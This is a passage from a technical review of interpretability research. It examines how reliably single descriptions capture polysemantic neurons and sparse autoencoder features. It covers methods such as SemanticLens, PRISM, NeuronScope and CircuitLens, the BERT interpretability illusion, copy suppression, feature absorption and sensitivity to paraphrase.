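When a component responds equally to several unrelated concepts, their average is a mediocre match for each, so a search for one of them will rank the component below those that respond only to that concept. The average may even lie close to something the component doesn't respond to. For example, the midpoint between "snow" and "dog" could be nearest to "husky".

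The 95/5 mixture is more worrying because the embedding matches the main mode almost perfectly, so nothing looks wrong. Yet a search for the minor mode would rank the component barely above unrelated ones. In practice, embeddings of unrelated texts are usually somewhat similar, so the similarity scores would be higher, but the minor mode would still have very little influence on the average.

### SemanticLens

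SemanticLens, which Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) present in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, gives each component one averaged embedding. They apply it to networks that classify images. For each neuron, SemanticLens takes about 30 of the images that activate it most strongly and crops each image to the part responsible for the activation. A version of CLIP, a model that places images and text in the same embedding space, then embeds the crops, and SemanticLens stores the average of those embeddings. A user can type "watermark" and get the neurons whose averages lie closest to that word's embedding.

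Averaging works well for a neuron with one mode. If all the crops show the same thing against different backgrounds, averaging their embeddings cancels out much of the background. Dreyer and colleagues found that the average usually worked better than individual embeddings, and that 30 images were enough for it to stabilize.

Dreyer and colleagues use two further measures to find neurons with several modes. Clarity is the average cosine between the embeddings of pairs of crops. It would be 1 for 30 identical crops and 0.48 for 30 crops split evenly between two orthogonal modes. The polysemanticity measure sorts the crops into two groups, adds up the embeddings in each group, and subtracts the cosine between the two sums from 1. The result is 0 for identical groups and 1 for unrelated groups, whatever their sizes. In user studies with more than 200 participants, their measures had correlations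 above 0.74 with people's judgements.

Since there are always two groups, the polysemanticity measure can show that a neuron has more than one mode but not how many. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (Gupta and Kumar, 2025) proposes a stricter index. It multiplies scores for the quality of the clusters, how well they match labelled categories, and how much they differ in meaning, so a neuron needs to score well on all three to get a high index.

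A neuron flagged by these measures still has only one embedding. SemanticLens gives it the label closest to that embedding, or no label if none matches better than an empty text. Dreyer and colleagues report that VGG-16, an older image network, has several polysemantic neurons and that these generally match the expected concepts less well. They recommend inspecting unmatched neurons by hand. Such an inspection of neurons that a ResNet-50 network uses to recognize oxen found responses to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks.

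Manual inspection is a reasonable safeguard for evenly mixed neurons, which match nothing well. It doesn't help with the 95/5 neuron, because a confident label for the main mode leaves nobody a reason to inspect it. The polysemanticity measure might detect this neuron if the 30 images include the minor mode. If the minor mode supplies 5% of the strong activations, a random 30 will miss it about 21% of the time. If the minor mode activates the neuron less strongly than the main mode, the top 30 may never include it.

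Dreyer and colleagues also used the labels to repair a network that detects skin cancer. In one layer of 512 neurons, they found and removed 40 that responded to rulers, plasters, reddened skin and other things that should not affect a diagnosis. This helped only slightly. Adding a red tint to images without melanoma still reduced accuracy by more than 20%, and only retraining made the network much less sensitive to it. Perhaps neurons with harmless labels also responded to redness as a second mode. The experiment didn't test this, and the network could also have detected redness through neurons they hadn't found.

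### Five descriptions instead of one

Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, give every component five descriptions. Their method, PRISM, works as follows:

1. They run web text through the model in excerpts of 512 tokens and average the component's activation over each excerpt. From the top 1% of these averages, they take 1,000 excerpts at evenly spaced percentiles.
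2. An embedding model turns each excerpt into a vector, and a standard clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the vectors into five groups.
3. Gemini 1.5 Pro reads the 20 strongest excerpts in each group, with the most active tokens in brackets, and writes a short label for what they have in common.
4. They embed the five labels and calculate the average cosine similarity between them. This is the polysemanticity score, and a *low* score means that the component is polysemantic.

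Since there are always five groups, the number of descriptions doesn't show how many modes a component has. A component with one mode should get five nearly identical descriptions, as happened with one that responds to units of time.

Neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL got much more varied labels. OpenAI had listed it as "possibly monosemantic", but PRISM's labels include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles before nouns. This is a clear warning against relying on one description, though the labels may be more related than they look. The phrase "a week" contains an indefinite article and is both a quantity and a time period, and personal stories contain many such phrases. PRISM groups excerpts by their overall content, while the neuron may respond to only a few tokens in each. A neuron with one trigger could therefore get labels for several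 of the topics in which that trigger occurs.

To test a description, Kopf and colleagues had Gemini write ten texts that fit it, then compared the component's activation on these with its activation on 1,000 unrelated texts. The score, called AUC, is the probability that a text fitting the description activates the component more than an unrelated one, so 0.5 is chance. For GPT-2 XL, they compared PRISM's descriptions with those of Bills and colleagues. For the other models, they compared them with single descriptions from a method by Gur-Arieh and colleagues that also uses the component's effects on the output.

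| Components | Best of PRISM's five | Average of PRISM's five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

The most impressive comparison, 0.85 against 0.64, is unfair because picking the best of five descriptions raises the score even if all five are wrong. In a sanity check, Kopf and colleagues gave each GPT-2 XL neuron five descriptions that PRISM had written for other neurons. On average these scored 0.52, which is about chance, but the best of the five scored 0.65, about the same as a single description meant for the neuron.

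Comparing 0.85 with 0.65 is fairer, and the gain is still large. The other four descriptions also seem to have some predictive value. If the best one averages 0.85 and all five average 0.65, the other four average 0.60. The same calculation gives 0.49 for the reassigned descriptions. These numbers fit a typical neuron with one clear mode and several weaker ones, but they also fit a neuron with a single mode that Gemini described five times with varying success. Distinguishing the two cases would require measuring how many of the neuron's firings each description accounts for, which AUC doesn't do.

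For SAE features, the advantage disappears. Kopf and colleagues conclude that neurons give more reliable interpretations than SAE features, but I attribute at least some of the difference to the test. Averaging over 512 tokens dilutes the activation of a feature that fires on only one or two of them. The paper's AUC formula also counts ties as failures. A sparse feature can be exactly zero on a whole text, so there may be many ties, which could explain why the average for Gemma falls below chance. The samples are also small, with about 60 components per model. For Gemma, the 95% confidence interval is 0.45 to 0.62 for the best of five descriptions and 0.49 to 0.67 for the single description, so the data don't show which is better.

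PRISM can also miss rare modes. Suppose only ten of the 1,000 strongest excerpts come from one mode. With only five groups, k-means will probably put these ten in a larger group, and the 20 excerpts Gemini reads may include none of them.

Kopf and colleagues also sampled from each quarter of the activation range. The best of five descriptions scored 0.85 for the top quarter and between 0.69 and 0.74 for the other three. Descriptions of randomly grouped, unrelated excerpts scored 0.68, so descriptions of the lowest quarter were hardly any better. However, this test is unsuitable for weak activations, because an accurate description of text that activates a neuron weakly will lead Gemini to write more text that activates it weakly, and the score will be low.

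The human check covered only six components. One co-author labelled their groups without seeing Gemini's labels, and rated how varied the labels were. The ratings correlated highly with the polysemanticity score. For one polysemantic neuron, the co-author and Gemini both found several modes but agreed on only some of them. Both mentioned special occasions and US presidents, but the co-author also listed separation and encryption, while Gemini listed recollection and personal experiences.

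### Other ways of separating the modes

NeuronScope, by Liu and colleagues, doesn't fix the number of modes in advance. GPT-4o writes several broad explanations of a neuron's strongest examples and splits them into single conditions, each beginning "This neuron activates when". An algorithm groups conditions with similar embeddings and keeps one from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each remaining condition in up to five rounds, each time proposing eight candidates and keeping the one with the best simulation score.

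Liu and colleagues applied this to four layers in each of three models. The ranges below cover the four layers, and the scores are simulation scores:

| Model | Modes per neuron | Score before rewriting | Score after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

Rewriting clearly helps, but the scores don't show that several descriptions are better than one, because the version without rewriting also gives each neuron several. The counts may also be atypical, because Liu and colleagues chose the 200 neurons in each layer that fire most often.

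The NeuronScope paper compares its method with an outside one only through examples, and some of these make NeuronScope's mode counts look inflated. The outside method describes neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama as responding to the names of certain US cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near the name of a university. NeuronScope gives three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns with notable institutions, and the names of any towns in the world. The second includes the first, and the third includes both. These are three guesses about how broad one mode is, and the outside method's single description may well be more useful.

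NeuronScope can also lose a mode. For neuron 8893 in the same layer, one of GPT-4o's initial explanations is about words like "calculate" and "compute", while the others are about comments, symbols and faulty code. The final list has six descriptions, all about code or its symbols, and omits calculation, which was the least similar to the rest.

NeuronScope groups statements about the examples, and PRISM groups the examples by content. Golimblevskaia and colleagues argue that similarity of meaning isn't always enough, because it ignores what caused the component to fire. Their method, CircuitLens, works with transcoder features and groups inputs by that cause.

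For each feature, CircuitLens samples 100 activating inputs from across the activation range. For every input, it lists the earlier features and attention heads that contributed strongly to the feature's activation. It then computes the similarity of each pair of lists by dividing the number of contributors they share by the number that appear in either list. If the first list is A, B and C and the second is B, C and D, the similarity is 2/4, or 0.5. A clustering algorithm groups inputs with similar lists. Before clustering, CircuitLens discards contributors that appear in too few of the inputs. This reduces noise but could also discard the cause of a rare mode.

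In Gemma 2 2B, the average number of clusters per feature was 1.05 in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. Features in the middle of the model may have several clusters without having several meanings. For example, feature 619 in layer 12 fires on things that the text has already mentioned or marks as definite with words like "the", "this", "former" or "latter". These words bring in different contributors and so produce several clusters, but a reader could fairly describe them all as "references to something already identified".

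A component can also seem to respond to several unrelated things when it actually responds to one property they share. Dreyer and colleagues found a mop-like concept in a ResNet-50 that the network uses to recognize both mops and Komondors, a breed of dog with a white, corded coat. The objects seem unrelated if we just list them, but "white cords" describes both. A neuron that fires on both river banks and banks that lend money may likewise be responding to the word "bank". A single description can be accurate in such cases if the explainer finds the shared property.

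CircuitLens's explainer describes each cluster separately and then combines the results into a single description, which can blur the modes together again. Golimblevskaia and colleagues report that CircuitLens produces fewer extremely unclear feature descriptions than methods that look only at activations. But CircuitLens also removes irrelevant words from the examples before the explainer reads them, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the clustering.

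### Do sparse autoencoders remove the problem?

An SAE is meant to give each concept its own feature, and some evidence suggests that SAE features come closer to this than neurons do. In Bricken and colleagues' blind ratings, features scored much higher than neurons. In Kopf and colleagues' tests, the Gemma features also had the most similar labels within each set of five, so they were the least polysemantic components by that measure.

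But SAEs don't seem to remove the problem entirely. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi write in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (2025) that automatic explanations of SAE features tend to be too broad and to ignore polysemanticity. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues write in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2026) that nobody had previously made a quantitative comparison to test whether SAE features are monosemantic.

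Separating concepts may also worsen a representation in other ways. *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings* (2024) describes an SAE with an extra training penalty for mixed meanings, tested on a toy network for handwritten digits. The penalty made the SAE's units more monosemantic but the representation somewhat less accurate and less sparse.

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, study this price mathematically. They assume that there is a known set of true concepts, each with its own direction, and define three quantities:

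- Rate (R) is the average number of features active on an input.
- Distortion (D) is the average squared error of the SAE's reconstruction.
- Polysemanticity (P) is the average, over all features, of 1 − c², where c is the feature's cosine with the closest true concept.

A feature that is an equal mixture of two orthogonal concepts has a cosine of 0.71 with each, like the averaged embedding above. Its polysemanticity is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. For an equal mixture of five concepts, it is 0.8.

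Their central object is the lowest rate that any SAE can reach while keeping distortion at or below D₀ and polysemanticity at or below P₀:

R*(D₀, P₀) = min { R : D ≤ D₀ and P ≤ P₀ }

Their first theorem is that this minimum can never fall when the limit on polysemanticity becomes stricter. A stricter limit leaves fewer SAEs to choose from, and the lowest value among them can't be below the lowest value in the full set. The same argument applies to distortion at a fixed rate. The theorem needs no special assumptions about the concepts, but it doesn't prove that a stricter limit raises the minimum. Mencattini and colleagues acknowledge that for some data the minimum can stay the same.

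Whether there is a price depends on which concepts occur together. Consider 100 texts. Ten mention thunder and lightning together, two mention only lightning, one mentions only thunder, 15 mention only snow, and the rest mention none of these. In the toy model, leaving out a concept that is present costs one unit of error. These are the results for three possible dictionaries:

| Features in the dictionary | Active features per text | Error per text |
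|---|---|---|
| Lightning; snow | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| Thunder with lightning; snow | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Thunder; lightning; snow | 0.38 | 0 |

With room for two features, the SAE does better on both counts if it combines thunder and lightning. A third feature would let it separate the concepts and make no errors, but it would use about 50% more features per text. Mencattini and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every feature stands for one concept, the rate and the distortion add up to the average number of concepts present, here 0.38. An SAE with separate concepts therefore needs a rate of at least 0.35 to reduce the distortion to 0.03, while the combined dictionary needs only 0.25.

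Whether concepts are combined in this way depends on how often they occur together, not on whether they are correlated. Two common concepts can occur together often by chance. Mencattini and colleagues give an example in which combining two uncorrelated concepts is beneficial, and another in which two strongly correlated concepts stay separate.

I think this theory only partly addresses the problem of summarizing a component with a single description. The label "thunderstorms" would suit the combined feature very well. The mixtures that are hardest to describe, such as citations and Korean text, involve concepts that rarely occur together. The theory's combined features would be hard to label mainly when the concepts are both common and unrelated.

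The calculations also rely on strong simplifying assumptions: concepts are fully present or absent, their directions are orthogonal, the SAE has no constant offsets, and each feature is a plain sum of whole concepts. The results about combining concepts apply to dictionaries with fewer features than concepts. Mencattini and colleagues relaxed some of these assumptions in an experiment with 20 artificial concepts in six dimensions, where the directions can't all be orthogonal. Stricter limits on polysemanticity still came with a higher rate or more distortion. No one knows the true concepts in a real language model, so no one can measure P there or check how much limiting polysemanticity raises the rate or distortion.

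Mencattini and colleagues therefore used their theory to test existing metrics. They took published SAEs for Gemma, with scores on nine metrics from a benchmark called SAEBench, and compared pairs in which one SAE had a rate and a distortion no higher than the other's. By their theory, the SAE with the tighter budget should be the more polysemantic one. They counted how often each metric gave the opposite order, which would be 0% for a perfect metric and 50% for a random one. They did this for two types of SAE, TopK and ReLU, which limit the number of active features in different ways. Four of the nine metrics show the range of results:

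| Metric | Wrong order, TopK SAEs | Wrong order, ReLU SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | 35% | 71% |
| Feature splitting | 44% | 41% |
| Feature absorption | 48% | 77% |
| Automated interpretability | 89% | 99% |

No metric did well, and automated interpretability, in which a language model judges descriptions of the features, did worst. This is weaker evidence against the metrics than it looks, because the theorem is about the best possible SAE for each budget, while the test compares SAEs that researchers have trained. One trained SAE can beat another on rate, distortion and polysemanticity at once without contradicting the theorem. Mencattini and colleagues present the test as a sign that current evaluations are misaligned, not as a definitive measurement of interpretability.

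Automated interpretability may also do badly here because it measures whether a short description predicts when a feature fires, which is different from measuring polysemanticity. The feature that combines thunder and lightning has a polysemanticity of 0.5, but "thunderstorms" would predict well when it fires, so someone who only wants a usable label would have no reason to reject it.

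## Does a description still hold on other texts and other wordings?

Descriptions of neurons can fail badly on a new corpus. Descriptions of SAE features seem to do better, and most of the features tested so far also fire on new texts that resemble their examples. A component may fire on something else when the text changes, or it may not fire on text that fits its description. The explainer usually has no evidence of either problem, because it is given only examples from one corpus on which the component fired.

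### One neuron with three apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied an older Google model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers. They treated each position in the list as a neuron, ran 624,712 sentences from four datasets through the model, and read the ten sentences that activated a neuron most strongly in each dataset. For neuron 221, they give examples from three of the datasets:

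| Dataset | Strongest sentences | Apparent meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from Quora | Questions about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears | Song titles |
| Passages from Wikipedia | Sentences that open with a date, about a stadium, an air battle and a record contract | Historical events |
| Online novels | People taking a document, a business card and a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat | Taking out an object |

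An explainer given only the Quora sentences would probably write "questions about the meaning of songs", which would fit all its examples but be useless for predicting which sentences in a novel activate the neuron.

Neuron 221 was not unusual, as the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets. Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained a neuron's top-activating sentences or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neuron sets, compared with 14% of the random sets.

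The annotators may have imagined some of these patterns. One annotator found 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another found 23 in 40. Most worryingly, both also found a pattern in 82% of the sets from *random directions*, which are arbitrary combinations of the 768 numbers. There is no particular reason to expect the model to use such a direction. A clear theme in the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence that the component represents that theme.

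Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion by how the model arranges sentences in space. Sentences from each dataset occupy their own region, and a simple classifier can tell the datasets apart. Within a region, sentences with similar content lie close together. The strongest sentences for any direction lie furthest along it, so in each dataset they tend to come from one small neighbourhood and have something in common.

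By analogy, someone who looked only at the five easternmost towns in Britain might conclude that "east" means "East Anglian", because all five are in East Anglia and have a similar climate and landscape. The five easternmost towns in mainland Spain are all in Catalonia and have other things in common.

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of concept:

- A **global** concept becomes more common as one moves in a certain direction, wherever one starts.
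- A **dataset-level** concept also has a direction, but the direction is meaningful only in the region that one dataset occupies.
- A **local** concept is just a cluster of similar sentences, and there is no direction in which it becomes steadily more common.

They argue that annotators mostly notice local concepts. In support, they found that top-activating sentences with a recognizable pattern resembled close neighbours more than sentences without one did. The measure was 0.026 for the first group and 0.010 for the second. Both values are small, but the difference is statistically significant.

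To look for global concepts, which hold across datasets, Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted the sentences in each of four datasets into five groups by a neuron's activation. They then checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. This would happen by chance for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. It happened for 23% to 30% of pairs within a single dataset, but only about 1.6% showed the same trend in all four. Four matching trends would almost never occur by chance, so they conclude that the model does have some global directions. Still, most trends in one dataset did not hold in all the others.

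How strongly a component's top examples activate it also depends on the corpus. When a neuron's top ten sentences were compared across two datasets, their activation ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top-ten sentence from one dataset activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other. The top examples in a small or specialized corpus may therefore come from the middle of the component's full activation range.

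### Do SAE features change their meaning too?

This illusion should be less common for SAE features. Each neuron in the BERT study had some value for every sentence, so every dataset had a top ten sentences for it, even a dataset that had nothing to do with the neuron. An SAE feature is zero on most text, so a feature for Arabic script may have no examples in a corpus without Arabic script.

One feature of Llama 3.1 8B kept its apparent meaning on a second corpus. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the feature as a signal of hallucination, based on a dataset of answers that models wrote from retrieved documents. The description also fitted the feature's strongest activations in 10,000 samples from a general collection of chatbot conversations. When GPT-5 used the description to predict the feature's activation on 24 new cases from the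 original dataset, its predictions correlated with the real values at 0.67. This evidence covers only one feature, which the researchers selected as useful, and they checked only its strongest activations in the second corpus.

The results of a larger comparison, *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026), at first seem much less favourable. It scored features on four corpora: the Pile, which matches the SAEs' training data; C4, another general web corpus; Wikipedia; and code from GitHub. It then measured how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that each feature scored the same on every corpus, and a value near 0 means that a feature's score on one corpus barely predicts its score on another. For detection scores, the value was 0.15 in Pythia-160M, a small model, and 0.41 in the larger Apertus-8B.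 For simulation scores, it was 0.03 and 0.16.

Some of this instability may reflect real specialization, since a feature for Python syntax should behave differently on Wikipedia and on GitHub. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, where specialization is a less plausible explanation.

However, drawing another random sample from the same corpus changed the scores about as much. The corresponding values for detection were 0.18 in Pythia and 0.07 in Apertus, and those for simulation were slightly below zero. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the scores are noisy than that features change their meaning. The descriptions also stayed similar in wording across conditions, according to automated measures of text similarity. Those measures are crude, but the result still differs from the change from song titles to historical events.

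### An attention head outside its original task

Studying a component on a wider range of text can also produce a simpler and more general description. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examined how GPT-2 Small completes sentences that mention two people and then repeat one of the names. For example, "John and Mary went shopping, and Mary handed a drink to" should be followed by "John". Some attention heads, which the paper calls Name Mover Heads, copy the remaining name, "John", to the output. Others, the Negative Name Mover Heads, make "John" less likely. The paper speculates that these negative heads help the model "hedge", so that it is penalized less for its mistakes.

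McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of the negative heads on OpenWebText, a replication of GPT-2's training data. They found that its main role has nothing to do with names in particular:

1. Earlier layers predict that the next token will be one that has already appeared in the text.
2. The head attends to the earlier appearance of that token.
3. The head lowers the token's score in the output.

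For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict a second "love". The head lowers the score for "love", which makes "war" more likely. In the task with John and Mary, the head also lowers the score for "John", but there the repeated word is correct. The description "makes the right name less likely" is therefore accurate for that task but misleading about the head in general, because the head improves the model's predictions on average.

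The same head also strongly suppresses the continuation of repeated sequences of random tokens, the opposite of what an induction head does. Someone who had studied only that task might have called it an "anti-induction head". Copy suppression seems to explain both narrower descriptions.

To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything except copy suppression. They kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most strongly expected to come next, and only the part of that output that lowered the token's own score. They then compared the damage with that from replacing the head's whole direct output with its average:

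effect explained = 1 − D(only copy suppression kept) / D(whole head replaced)

Here D is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predicted probabilities move from their original values. The result was 76.9%. McDougall and colleagues believed that this was the most comprehensive description of a component in a language model at the time, but the percentage depends on what one measures:

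| What one measures | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Change in predicted probabilities | 76.9% |
| The same, for the 1% of cases where the head matters most | 88.1% |
| Net change in prediction error | 82% |
| Size of the change in prediction error, whether up or down | 45% |

The last two numbers differ so much because the head makes predictions worse almost as often as it makes them better, and many of these effects cancel out in the net figure. The 45% counts them all, which makes it more relevant for understanding what the head is doing in a particular case.

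The 76.9% also somewhat overstates how well the description fits. When McDougall and colleagues applied the restrictions to other heads in the last three layers, many kept more than half of their effect, although none kept as much as this one. Some of the 76.9% may therefore reflect how mild the restrictions are.

The description "suppresses repeated words" is too narrow for the attention head that McDougall and colleagues studied, because the head also suppresses close variants of those words. In 42% of the cases they examined, the earlier token was among the ten that the head suppressed most but wasn't first. In 90% of those cases, the most suppressed token was a close variant, such as "prison" when the text contained "prisons". The description is also too broad, because the head has little effect on many function words, such as "of" and "the". McDougall and colleagues do not explain exactly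 when the head acts or how strongly. The effect of steering can also depend on context, so knowing a component's general role may not be enough to predict its effect on a given text.

### Text that should activate a feature but doesn't

Sometimes a feature does not activate on texts that match its description because the description is too broad. *SAEExplainer* gives the example of a feature that Neuronpedia describes as instructions for web development. Texts written to fit this description did not activate the feature, while texts about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Another feature had the description "third-person singular verbs" but responded to the word "Hates" in film titles.

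Better descriptions would fix these two cases. But a feature can also be silent on some texts that seem just like the ones that activate it, and then no short description will fit. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tried to isolate this problem by testing features without using descriptions:

1. They collected 15 short passages that activate a feature, ten of them from the strongest activations.
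2. GPT-4.1-mini read the passages and wrote ten new ones with the same shared properties and about as much variety.
3. The feature's sensitivity was the fraction of the new passages on which it fired.

In early trials, they gave the language model an automated description of the feature along with the 15 examples. Adding the description made the new passages less likely to activate the feature, and they think this was because some descriptions were too general.

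Tian and colleagues applied the test to an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 10,000 randomly sampled features, 2,061 remained after filtering, and most of these had high sensitivity. Among the 1,347 with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on a fifth or fewer.

The low scores mostly reflect features failing to activate on good imitations, rather than GPT-4.1-mini writing bad ones. Human raters compared passages with a feature's real examples, without knowing where the passages came from. They rated 79% of the generated passages that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. Only one of the 62 failed passages seemed unrelated, while all 16 passages written for other features seemed weakly related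 or unrelated.

Chance may explain some of the 82 features' low counts, since each feature had only ten passages. If a feature fires on 80% of suitable passages and the ten are independent, it has about a 3% chance of firing on five or fewer. The chance of firing on two or fewer is below 0.01%, so chance is unlikely to explain the 23 worst features. Tian and colleagues also note that, for three of the eight features with high interpretability scores and zero sensitivity, the passages began with the words meant to activate the feature. This may have left too little context.

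The larger uncertainty is about the features that the filter removed. A feature had to fire at least 15 times in two million tokens, which excluded rare features. It also had to fire on at least 90% of its examples after the researchers shortened them to about ten tokens on either side of the activating token. This excluded many features that depend on distant context. In a separate set of 112 smaller SAEs, the shortening filter removed about 36% of the features and raised average sensitivity from 0.83 to 0.98.

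The filter for shortened examples is a reasonable way to keep missing context from lowering a feature's score, but it also excludes features that need distant context, which a short description could easily get wrong. The encouraging result therefore applies to fairly common features with nearby triggers, which made up about a fifth of the sample.

Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 in SAEs with 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 in those with a million, so the proportion of passages on which a feature did not fire roughly doubled. Tian and colleagues found the same decline in seven types of SAE, and it remained after they adjusted for how often features fire. The filter removed 79% of features from the larger SAEs and 51% from the smaller ones, so the comparison covers a smaller share of the larger SAEs.

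### How a specific feature can silence a general one

One reason for gaps like these is feature absorption. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes its discovery using first letters, a convenient test because everyone agrees on which words start with S. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 seems to represent "starts with S". It fires on most such words but not on "short", where feature 1085 fires instead. Feature 1085's examples are all variants of "short".

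The model can still identify S as the first letter of "short" because feature 1085 also carries that information. Its direction overlaps with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as feature 6510's does. But feature 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 does on other S-words, so the two contribute about the same amount. When Chanin and colleagues switched off feature 1085, the model's preference for "S" as the first letter of "short" fell sharply. When they removed the "starts with S" part of its direction before switching the feature off, there was no significant effect.

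The penalty that makes SAEs sparse can lead a "starts with S" feature to stay off on some words that start with S. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are separate directions at right angles, each with length 1, and that the word "short" contains one unit of each. An SAE with one feature for each direction needs two activations of 1, for a total of 2. An SAE with a feature that points halfway between them needs a single activation of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstruct the word perfectly, but the second has a lower penalty. The second solution works only if the "starts with S" feature stays off when the word is "short", so training pushes the SAE to learn this exception.

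Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one feature for each. They then made the second concept, which was present 5% of the time, occur only with the first, which was present 25% of the time. The first feature stopped firing whenever the second concept was present, so it missed a fifth of the cases where the first concept was present. Whenever it fired, though, the first concept was present.

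Both descriptions lose something when this happens. The examples of feature 6510 contain only words that start with S, so an explainer can't tell from them that "short" is missing. For feature 1085 it will write "the word *short*", which leaves out the information about the first letter. An accurate description of feature 6510 would need a list of exceptions that nobody could guess from the concept. The usual scores can also miss these exceptions, depending on which texts they include.

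Feature splitting, in which a larger SAE divides one concept among several features, is less harmful than absorption. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". A person can describe both features accurately, and together they cover the concept.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds for Gemma and several for small Llama and Qwen models. It was more common in larger and sparser SAEs. They think their measure underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general feature does not activate at all and a single other feature has by far the largest effect. However, all the evidence from real models concerns first letters. Every occurrence of "short" starts with S, and this kind of strict hierarchy causes absorption.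 It is unclear how often absorption affects looser concepts, such as deception.

The Matryoshka SAE reduces absorption by nesting several dictionaries of increasing size inside one another. The smaller dictionaries have to reconstruct the activations on their own, so they need general features that work without the specific ones. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the design substantially reduced absorption in a standard benchmark on Gemma 2 2B. But the Matryoshka SAEs that Tian and colleagues tested also became less sensitive as they grew, so absorption may not be the only cause of the decline.

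A general feature can also fire more weakly, rather than stop firing, when a more specific feature fires. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, call this soft absorption and report that it affects current SAEs trained on images. For instance, the more strongly a "tennis racket" feature fires on a picture, the less a "tennis" feature might fire. An explainer given only the pictures on which "tennis" fires most strongly could then receive few that show rackets, even though rackets are among the clearest signs of tennis.

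### Rare features and paraphrases

The sensitivity study has a gap on rare features, and a newer experiment suggests that they are less reliable. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase of it. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2. These keep only the k strongest features, so a feature can drop out just because others become stronger.

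As they increased the dictionary from 3,072 to 12,288 features and k from 32 to 128, the sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.650 to 0.585. Common features were much more stable and went from 0.998 to 0.956. To find out which of the two changes was responsible, the researchers trained SAEs with every combination of three dictionary sizes and three values of k. The table gives the average sensitivity of rare features:

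| What they varied | Smallest | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| k (32, 64, 128) | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Dictionary size (3,072, 6,144, 12,288) | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

A larger k made rare features less reliable, while dictionary size made almost no difference. Tian and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with lower sensitivity in larger dictionaries and higher sensitivity in SAEs with more active features. This could be because they tested much larger dictionaries, excluded rare features, and used new passages that could repeat the original trigger words, whereas a paraphrase replaces many of them. Someone would need to run both tests on the same SAEs before we could say that either setting is the general cause.

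Features that only just make the cutoff are the most likely to stop being active when a text is paraphrased. Of the active features closest to the cutoff, 94.1% were no longer active on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it. One rare feature was the last of the 128 selected for a sentence, and it fell to rank 155 on a paraphrase with the same content, so it was no longer active. This is partly reassuring for someone using a description, because a feature that fires well above the cutoff will probably stay active when the wording changes.

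Huang, Jiang and colleagues then added a training penalty to keep a feature ranked above its closest competitors on the paraphrase. On 1,712 new pairs of texts, the penalty raised the sensitivity of rare features from 0.467 to 0.555, with almost no increase in reconstruction error. A rare feature that was active on a text was still inactive on the paraphrase nearly half the time. Results for other models varied widely. Without the penalty, rare features in the larger SAEs had a sensitivity of 0.929 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.647 in Gemma 2 9B, and the penalty did not help in Gemma.

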